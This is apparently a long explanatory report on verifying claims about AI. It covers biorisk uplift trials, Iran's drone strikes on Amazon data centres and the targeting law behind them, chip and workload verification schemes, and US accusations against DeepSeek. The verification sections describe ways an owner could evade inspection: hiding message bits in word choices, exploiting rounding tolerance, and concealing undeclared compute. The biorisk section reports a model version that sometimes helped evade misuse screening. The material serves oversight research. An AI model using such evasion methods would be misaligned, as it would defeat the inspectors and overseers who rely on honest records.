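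Other experts were more alarmed. In April 2026 The New York Times reported that chatbots had given biosecurity specialists detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes Stanford microbiologist David Relman as saying one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient.

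Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had been less confident when they introduced their safeguards. Their reply also leaves out how much work a model can save. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

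Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a layperson would miss. But they also ask better questions than a novice and notice more of the model's mistakes, so a session that alarms a virologist may not show what a novice would achieve. Without a comparison group, nobody can measure how much of the same advice an internet search would have provided.

### Written exercises with a comparison group

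Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet. Anthropic measured it by giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants using Claude 4 models received much higher marks from biodefence experts and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic called such exercises "imperfect proxies" for an attack because they don't test access to materials, practical skill or persistence.

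AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for a virology task. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of the two groups' success rates is smaller. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives the AI group a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

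*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. According to a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. All three studies found a large benefit, but none required participants to do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

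### The laboratory trial

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest test of whether such help carries over to practical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

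The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they could not ask other people for help.

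The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. They could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. The staff who assessed participants' samples did not know which group each sample came from, much as OPCW laboratories do not know which coded vial holds the real sample.

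Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

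Some other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a single significant comparison would be, because the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

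The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than one from an analysis planned in advance.

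Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models declined during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

The trial was easier than making a weapon in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas a determined group could take years and recruit someone with experience.

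The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic helped pay for the work. The forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication but no authority over the trial's design. The advance registration and blind assessment protect well against a biased result.

### What newer models change

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 made their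 final attempt with the right materials and method, so the success rate for the practical part was as high as 41%, not 21%.

The models in the trial had often given the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks. Even so, the trial's result is a poor guide to what newer models could do.

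SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. The testers also found a safeguard fault in an early version, which rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop misuse when its classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full public safeguards had refused them throughout.

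These computer-based tests evaluated a current model, while the trial took place in a real laboratory but used models that were more than a year old by December 2026. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would do more to settle the question than another computer-based test.

### Is the danger overstated or understated?

People who think the danger is overstated point to the work that has to be done away from the computer. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and that all of them must succeed. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1%, so help with a few of them makes little difference.

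The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. The trial estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. If that held for every step, each step would have a 71% chance of success, and the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. If the model helped with only one step, the chance would rise to 1.1%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many of the physical steps a model can help with. The real steps are also not independent, since a person who is good at one is likely to be good at others.

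Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think the danger is understated. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a novice's lack of tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice and hard to write down) is weak protection. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, which supports Olvera.

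Studies of novices could also miss the people AI helps most. OpenAI's experts expected users with laboratory experience to benefit most, and Active Site excluded such people from its trial. Fewer people have that experience, but they would need less help than novices.

Attacks might not increase in proportion to uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. In that case, they thought, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their answer is only a judgment, but it allows for other obstacles, including how few people want to start an epidemic.

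### What stays secret

As with hacking tests, evaluators keep biology questions secret so that attackers cannot learn from them and developers cannot train models on them. Anthropic also withholds the details of the attacks it worries about most, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them.

Some tests need to stay secret only temporarily. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked its model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Once the academics publish, outsiders could check OpenAI's scoring without learning anything new about weapons.

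The few outsiders who have seen the hazardous material include government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, and specialists the companies consulted, among them staff of SecureBio and Deloitte. There is no international biological weapons inspectorate that could demand access.

SecureBio contributed to much of this evidence. It wrote questions that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, tested models for OpenAI, advised Anthropic on possible attacks, and helped reanalyse the Active Site trial. Its staff also argue publicly that others underestimate the danger. None of this makes its work unreliable, and its finding of no distinct jump in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it does not always warn of danger. But when two companies report high scores on SecureBio's questions, their results are not independent evidence that those questions measure the danger.

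Summaries with the hazardous details removed can still be informative. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the dates of access, the versions tested and a fault that OpenAI had to correct. Anthropic's planning exercise is harder to judge because readers cannot see the marking scheme, so they cannot tell whether a much higher mark means a workable plan or a better one that would still fail. Active Site could publish its tasks, pass marks and statistics because it used harmless materials, so outsiders can criticise the trial in detail.

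AISI has also run laboratory studies with novices. It reports that they can succeed at hard tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues did not find that correlation. The correlation does not show that the model caused the success, because more diligent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. AISI says it aims to release more of these results. It could publish the number of participants and the success rates with and without AI while keeping the tasks secret.

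## Amazon data centres struck in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The buildings were part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Iran said the data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. As at Al-Shifa, outsiders had to work out whether an accusation about a dual-use building was true after the building had been attacked.

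### The strikes and Iran's explanations

AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes shut down two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

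News outlets reported Iran's reasons in different words. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes the Iranian agency Fars as saying that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain centre "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. The Intercept reports that the aim was to highlight that role. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards chose Bahrain because AWS hosted US military work there. The wording matters because Iran would be admitting that it did not know the centre's role if it attacked to identify it, whereas in the Tom's Hardware account Iran claims to know.

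The drone in Bahrain did not hit the data centre directly. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that it is unclear whether Iran narrowly missed the building or was attacking something else nearby. If it was attacking something else, Iran must have invented its reason for hitting the centre afterwards.

Iran attacked again in July. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards announced on 21 July that they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. AWS services in Bahrain were already disrupted, so an outage could not confirm the new strike. The Guards released sharp satellite photographs of damage at two sites, Zallaq and Askar, and Bloomberg compared them with images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite.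 Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* reports that an analyst confirmed damage at both sites but could not tell how extensive it was. One pixel in a Sentinel-2 image covers ten metres by ten, so a building of 20,000 square metres takes up only about 200 pixels. Two American companies sell much sharper images, but the US government had asked them to limit what they released from the region.

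An independent check therefore supported the Guards' claim to have hit the sites, but no one independently checked their claim about what the computers inside were doing. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the United States also attacked an Iranian data centre, and counts at least five data centres attacked by the two countries.

### Amazon's military work and the Gulf buildings

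Iran had good reason to associate Amazon with the US military. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, states that AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. According to Georgia Tech, when members of the armed forces use Anthropic's Claude, it usually runs in a secure AWS cloud for secret government data. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes reports that AI-assisted systems helped the United States find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

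None of this establishes what ran in the three buildings. Two days after the strikes, DefenseScoop asked AWS whether any US government or military work had run there, and a spokesperson did not answer directly. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* quotes Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, as saying AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States. He thought the Gulf buildings could still have held data from contractors, or data unrelated to operations. In April the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information on whether the centres were directly contributing to military operations (*Clouds of war*, 2026).

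US rules support Gorman's account. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that cloud contractors must store Pentagon data within the United States unless it is on military premises or an authorised official permits otherwise. But they add that the military might want computers in the Gulf because data takes time to travel, so armed forces often run AI on computers close to the fighting. They think that if the US military used these centres at all, it more likely used them to run AI than to store data.

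Iran's accusation was about the United States, but military work for Bahrain or the Emirates could also have made a data centre a lawful target, because Iran started an armed conflict with both by attacking them. Bahrain has moved about 85% of its government data to AWS since 2019. Most government data is civilian, and nobody has said publicly whether any of the data Bahrain moved was military.

In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands. An ordinary commercial data centre can therefore hold military intelligence from a war thousands of kilometres away. This makes Iran's suspicion plausible, but the same suspicion would apply to almost any large data centre.

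### The law of targeting

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. The test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it, but the test also binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

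- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

Klonowska and Schmitt applied these conditions to data centres in Just Security. A centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for military operations would meet the first condition. One that only stores personnel records for civilian employees with no military role would not. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, since the particular building must serve the military or be expected to do so. The second condition excludes hypothetical advantages. An attack can meet it even if copies of the data exist elsewhere, although the advantage would be smaller.

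Other lawyers gave similar answers. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that legality depends on what the particular facility is doing at the time. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, considered any centre that supports the Pentagon's cloud contract a lawful target. When asked about an Amazon centre in Indiana whose chips helped to build Claude, he replied that past training would not make it a target, but that currently training a model for military operations could.

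**Doubt and the duty to verify.** An attacker must decide whether a building is a military objective before attacking it. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian, and the Pentagon's law of war manual tells commanders to do so unless their information indicates otherwise. The attacker does not need absolute certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt describe how the acceptable level of doubt varies with factors such as the target's value and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. But it is unlawful to attack a building to find out whether it is a military objective, so if Fars reported Iran's motive accurately, the strike was unlawful.

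The two lawyers thought it more likely that Iran had attacked because the United States or others might have been using the centres. They did not reach a verdict, because legality depends on what Iran knew at the time, but they concluded that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the centres and none was almost certain to do so. The public evidence shows a connection between the US military and Amazon, but none between the military and these buildings. Unless Iran had better information that it has not released, it did not have enough to overcome the presumption. The same applies to July, when Iran's stated reason, according to Goldman, was that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence efforts.

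Even a data centre that does military work may hold far more civilian data. The attacker must then judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel would leave it out, because they treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross would include it, and might require a cyberattack on the military servers instead if that would achieve the same result. Both views would count patients harmed by the loss of a medical service, but not customers who merely could not use their banking apps.

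Defending governments must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, for example by keeping military computing out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, but it also asks governments and operators to take precautions to prevent data centres from becoming lawful targets.

The law therefore requires an attacker to know what a given centre supports, which is very hard to find out from outside. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that even the provider may not be able to tell. The Intercept had earlier reported that Google executives worried about this in the case of the Israeli military.

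### What satellites and power use can show

Satellite images are good evidence of a data centre's size and progress. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, uses this case to show why company announcements need an independent check, though it acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

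Images can also expose a broken rule if the rule concerns something visible. Aerial images commissioned in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis run by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permission for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

An analyst can estimate a centre's electricity use by counting its cooling towers and chillers, since nearly all the power that computers consume turns into heat. For Colossus, this method gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. The site has about 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, so the published figure works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the estimated range could power between 133,000 and 333,000 GPUs. That is an uncertainty of 200,000 chips, whereas Baker and colleagues count thousands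 of chips working for several months as large-scale AI.

Visible-light images do not show the chips or what they are doing. Unknown data centres are also hard to spot in these images, because a large hall can resemble a warehouse and a smaller centre may occupy an ordinary office building. Heat-sensing satellites may help show whether a hall is running. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across.

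### Why computation leaves little evidence

Making sarin leaves characteristic chemicals that can last for years. Computation leaves no such residue in a chip, which does arithmetic by switching tiny electrical circuits on and off and then reuses them for the next calculation. Examining the chip would therefore not reveal whether it had been used to design a toxin or a medicine. The only lasting evidence is stored data, such as models, results and logs, which the owner can delete, encrypt or move to another country.

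Working chips leave a trace in their power use. During training, thousands of them repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. When a finished model answers users, power use depends more on demand. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current supplied to Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use of a model, and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain bursts of training hidden in what the operator declared as ordinary use, the kind of cheating an inspector would need to detect.

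This evidence can at best identify the type of computation. Answering a student's question and summarising an intercepted call may use the same program and the same chips, and differ only in the text being processed. Baker and colleagues therefore regard power measurements as a way to distinguish developing a model from using it, but too coarse to enforce a ban on one particular kind of development or use.

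Power meters can also reveal undeclared work, because chips doing extra work use more electricity than the declared work needs. The host discloses little, since a power reading does not contain the model or the customers' data. But the inspector has to calculate how much power the declared work should have used, and nobody has fully solved that problem. If the calculation is uncertain by 5%, a site with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. The meters also have to be installed before the work takes place.

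Researchers have therefore proposed ways to make data centres produce evidence as they run. Most assume an agreement between rival governments, in which each lets the other check its computers without revealing its models, its customers' data or its military secrets.

### Declared inventories

The simplest proposal is a register of AI chips. Owners would declare how many chips they have and where they keep them, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips from manufacture until destruction. Baker and colleagues call this verifying the chips' chain of custody, and suggest supporting the inspections with video cameras and identification marks that are hard to copy.

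Sampling is good at detecting large discrepancies. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95^60). They need to see only the serial numbers, so the visit reveals few secrets apart from the layout of the building. The host's staff can accompany them throughout.

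The method fails for chips that were never on the register, including smuggled ones and many sold before the register began. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If the register missed 1% of them, an owner could assemble about 40,000 chips without any serial number appearing to be missing. Finding those chips would depend on sales records, satellite images and informants.

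A register is less technically demanding than the other proposals, and inspectors already count declared items in nuclear and chemical arms control. But it would show only how much computing capacity a country has. In Bahrain, a register could have shown whether the buildings contained chips suitable for running large AI models. That would have been relevant to Klonowska and Schmitt's suggestion about AI near the battlefield, but the register could not have shown who was using the chips.

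### Monitoring network traffic

A network tap copies or records the data passing through a cable. Taps inside a data centre could record a random sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors could compare the sample with the work the owner declared. If an owner claims that 10,000 chips are answering separate questions from customers, heavy traffic among all of them would suggest that they are instead training a model together.

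*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes tapping every link between the data centre and the outside world. To protect secrets, the owner keeps the original data and inspectors receive only hashes, the short codes that Anthropic also uses to commit itself to undisclosed software flaws. Inspectors can later select a hash and ask the owner to load the matching data onto a separate group of computers, which repeats the computation and checks the answer. The design covers only the recording. Other systems would have to repeat the computation and judge whether the work was permitted.

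A boundary tap makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, though it does not directly prevent the work itself. An owner could still hide the results in ordinary traffic, for example by letting the choice between two equally good words carry one binary digit of a secret message. A centre that produced ten billion tokens a day and hid one digit in every hundred tokens could secretly send out 12.5 megabytes a day. That is enough for a long written report, but a one-terabyte model would take about 220 years. The tap would therefore protect much better against the secret export of a large model than of a short answer, such as a list of targets.

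Taps inside the centre are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and sharing it could make theft easier. The host would also worry that the taps could be used to spy on its computers or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine a simple, openly published design, watch the devices being made and keep them off the internet.

The most thorough version is a long way from use, because much of the hardware that connects AI chips is proprietary or built into the same package as the chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less of the traffic.

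### Saved records of workloads

Other proposals would have the chips keep the records. A chip could issue a signed certificate stating that it produced a particular model from particular code and data. Inspectors could then trace a model's history, or confirm that a given answer came from the model the owner had declared.

Secrecy would depend on confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The owner and the inspector would approve the program in advance. The program could examine a secret model and release only "pass" or "fail", with a signature proving that nobody had altered it. AISI has used an early version in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

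An owner could forge certificates by breaking the chip's security, or might delete inconvenient ones without breaking it. Chip security has a mixed history. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

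*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that this approach still needed research before governments could rely on it. The main limitation it identified was that the existing versions for GPUs did not support work spread over several chips, whereas training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a company saves its work in blocks, with hashes and a record of the state at the start and end of each. A customer can recompute any block in a sealed area and check whether the result matches. Because the company calculates the hashes itself, they show only that the record has not changed since they were calculated, and recomputation is needed to show that the record was correct. The system was built for customers who want to check a supplier. A government trying to deceive inspectors would control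 the building, the staff and perhaps the chip designers, and could attack the system in ways that a company selling AI services probably would not.

### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can also test declared work by repeating part of it. The owner divides a training run into segments and saves the model's state between them. After the owner has committed to these records, the inspectors choose some segments at random, rerun them on computers they trust and compare the results.

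Suppose a developer declares a year's work as 10,000 segments and has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors repeat 300 segments chosen at random, which takes 3% of the original computing, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If the developer has falsified ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Like a chip inventory, this method detects cheating well only when it is on a large scale.

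Repeating an AI computation exactly is difficult because of rounding. AI chips do many calculations at once, at low precision, and the order in which they add numbers can vary. For example, if a computer that rounds every result to two significant figures adds 4 to 100, it gets 104, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 100 gives 108, which it rounds to 110. The computer rounded correctly both times, so an inspector who repeats the work cannot treat every difference as evidence of cheating.

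*Trusting What You Cannot See* deals with this by accepting results that are close enough. That may be adequate for a customer, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a cheat could exploit the tolerance to send hidden messages, or to alter the software and conceal extra work. The paper proposes reproducing a model's answers bit for bit, so that any difference would need an explanation. This is the better standard for an agreement between rivals, if it works on the equipment that both sides use.

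The repetition needs the model and the data, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose running it on a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspector would supply and secure the machines, while the owner would control the room and check everything that leaves it. The researchers also warn that an owner may be able to fabricate convincing records of training that never took place, so inspectors need additional tests for forgery.

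Repeating declared work also does not reveal undeclared work. A developer could truthfully declare 80% of its computing, pass every test and use the rest for something forbidden. Inspectors would need power meters or network taps to notice that the declared work did not account for all the chips. Researchers can already repeat computations on a small scale, but a system that rival governments could trust still needs secure shared computers, reliable power accounting and tests by people trying to defeat it.

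### What could have settled the claim about Bahrain

Even if all four systems had worked perfectly in Bahrain, they might not have settled the legal question. They are designed to check which models, code and data an owner used, but Iran's accusation was about who the customer was and what the customer was using them for. If an American officer and a Bahraini student were using the same model, the inspectors could have told the two uses apart only by knowing who sent each request or by reading it.

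Amazon's customer accounts and the Pentagon's authorisations would have been better evidence than the chips, because they could show whether a military customer had rented computers in the region and whether an official had approved storing military data there. Even an honest search could miss military use if a contractor had rented the computers under its own name. Neither Amazon nor the Pentagon would show these records to Iran, but a cleared reviewer from a country outside the war could have read them and published a one-line answer.

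The United States also had a reason not to answer. If it had declared some data centres free of military work, Iran could have concentrated on the others. Any answer would also soon have been out of date, because a cloud customer can move work to another building or country without moving any equipment. As with the clean samples from Barzah, a result from one day would have been weak evidence about the next month.

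Separating military from civilian computing would make verification much easier. Microsoft reserves two of its American cloud regions for the Pentagon. Amazon also has Pentagon-only regions, and it sells the military self-contained data centres that can be placed on a base. If a government kept all its military work in such places, an inspector at an ordinary data centre would only have to confirm that no military customer was using it. The separate buildings would be more obvious targets, but an attack on them would put fewer civilian services at risk.

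The strikes may have destroyed some of the evidence. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three Emirati zones, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still copy. If Amazon keeps its account and billing records outside the Gulf, as seems likely, a reviewer could still use them to check whether any military customer was renting computers in those buildings on 1 March.

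## US accusations against Chinese AI developers, 2025 and 2026

US accusations against Chinese AI developers are hard to check because most of the evidence belongs to intelligence agencies, American AI companies or the accused. In June 2025 a US official accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of evading export controls on chips and helping China's military. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of copying the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale".

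### DeepSeek's chips and its military links

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, alarmed American investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. It had reported that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only about $5.6 million. The US government was trying to keep the most powerful American chips out of China, so people asked whether DeepSeek had managed without them or had obtained them secretly.

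In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official also said that the company had large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules bar from China, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. The most specific evidence was a count of more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not verify this count.

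DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia said its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, not H100s. Nvidia had an interest in that answer, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales.

Whether DeepSeek violated US export controls depends on which chips it had and when it got them. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the controls of October 2022, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened the controls a year later. The H100 was restricted almost from its launch. A large stock of H800s in Hangzhou could therefore be legal, but DeepSeek would need to explain how it got even one rack of H100s there.

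The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Patria.cz's *Čínské firmy trénují modely AI v cizině*, a Czech summary of a Financial Times report, cites a source who said that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans. Such a stockpile would explain the H800s but not the H100s. Smuggling was possible, since Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimates that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in a few months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, but the figure does not show who bought them.

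The procurement records are weak evidence of willing support. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a military laboratory can run them without the company's knowledge. A purchase notice that mentions DeepSeek may describe another firm's server running the free software. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had also trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That does not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic helped them. A contract, a payment or a DeepSeek engineer's work on a military project would be much better evidence against DeepSeek.

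### Checking DeepSeek's training figures

Outsiders can check one part of DeepSeek's account with arithmetic. In its technical report of December 2024, the company stated that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for any one token. It also stated that training V3 took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million hours of H800 time.

Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The total is 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2.788 million chip-hours equal about ten billion seconds, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of the H800's maximum for 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its maximum for the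 faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both fractions are plausible, so the reported figures are consistent with each other.

The check could have exposed a false claim of only 500,000 chip-hours, because each chip would have needed to run at more than 90% of its 8-bit maximum, which is unrealistic for a large training run. But it would not catch every false figure. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used. If it had used twice as many as it reported, each chip would have averaged about 650 trillion operations a second, which is fast but possible.

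The calculation also does not show how many chips DeepSeek owned or where they came from. The company reported using 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days for the run. The 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek could have supplied the same number of chip-hours in 56 hours. The run could therefore have been done on a small, legal cluster or on a much larger, partly smuggled one.

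### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant teaching a model to match another's probabilities, but now usually means training on text the stronger model has written. Developers routinely distil their own models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

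American companies accused Chinese AI developers before the US government did. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mostly China-based groups of similar campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

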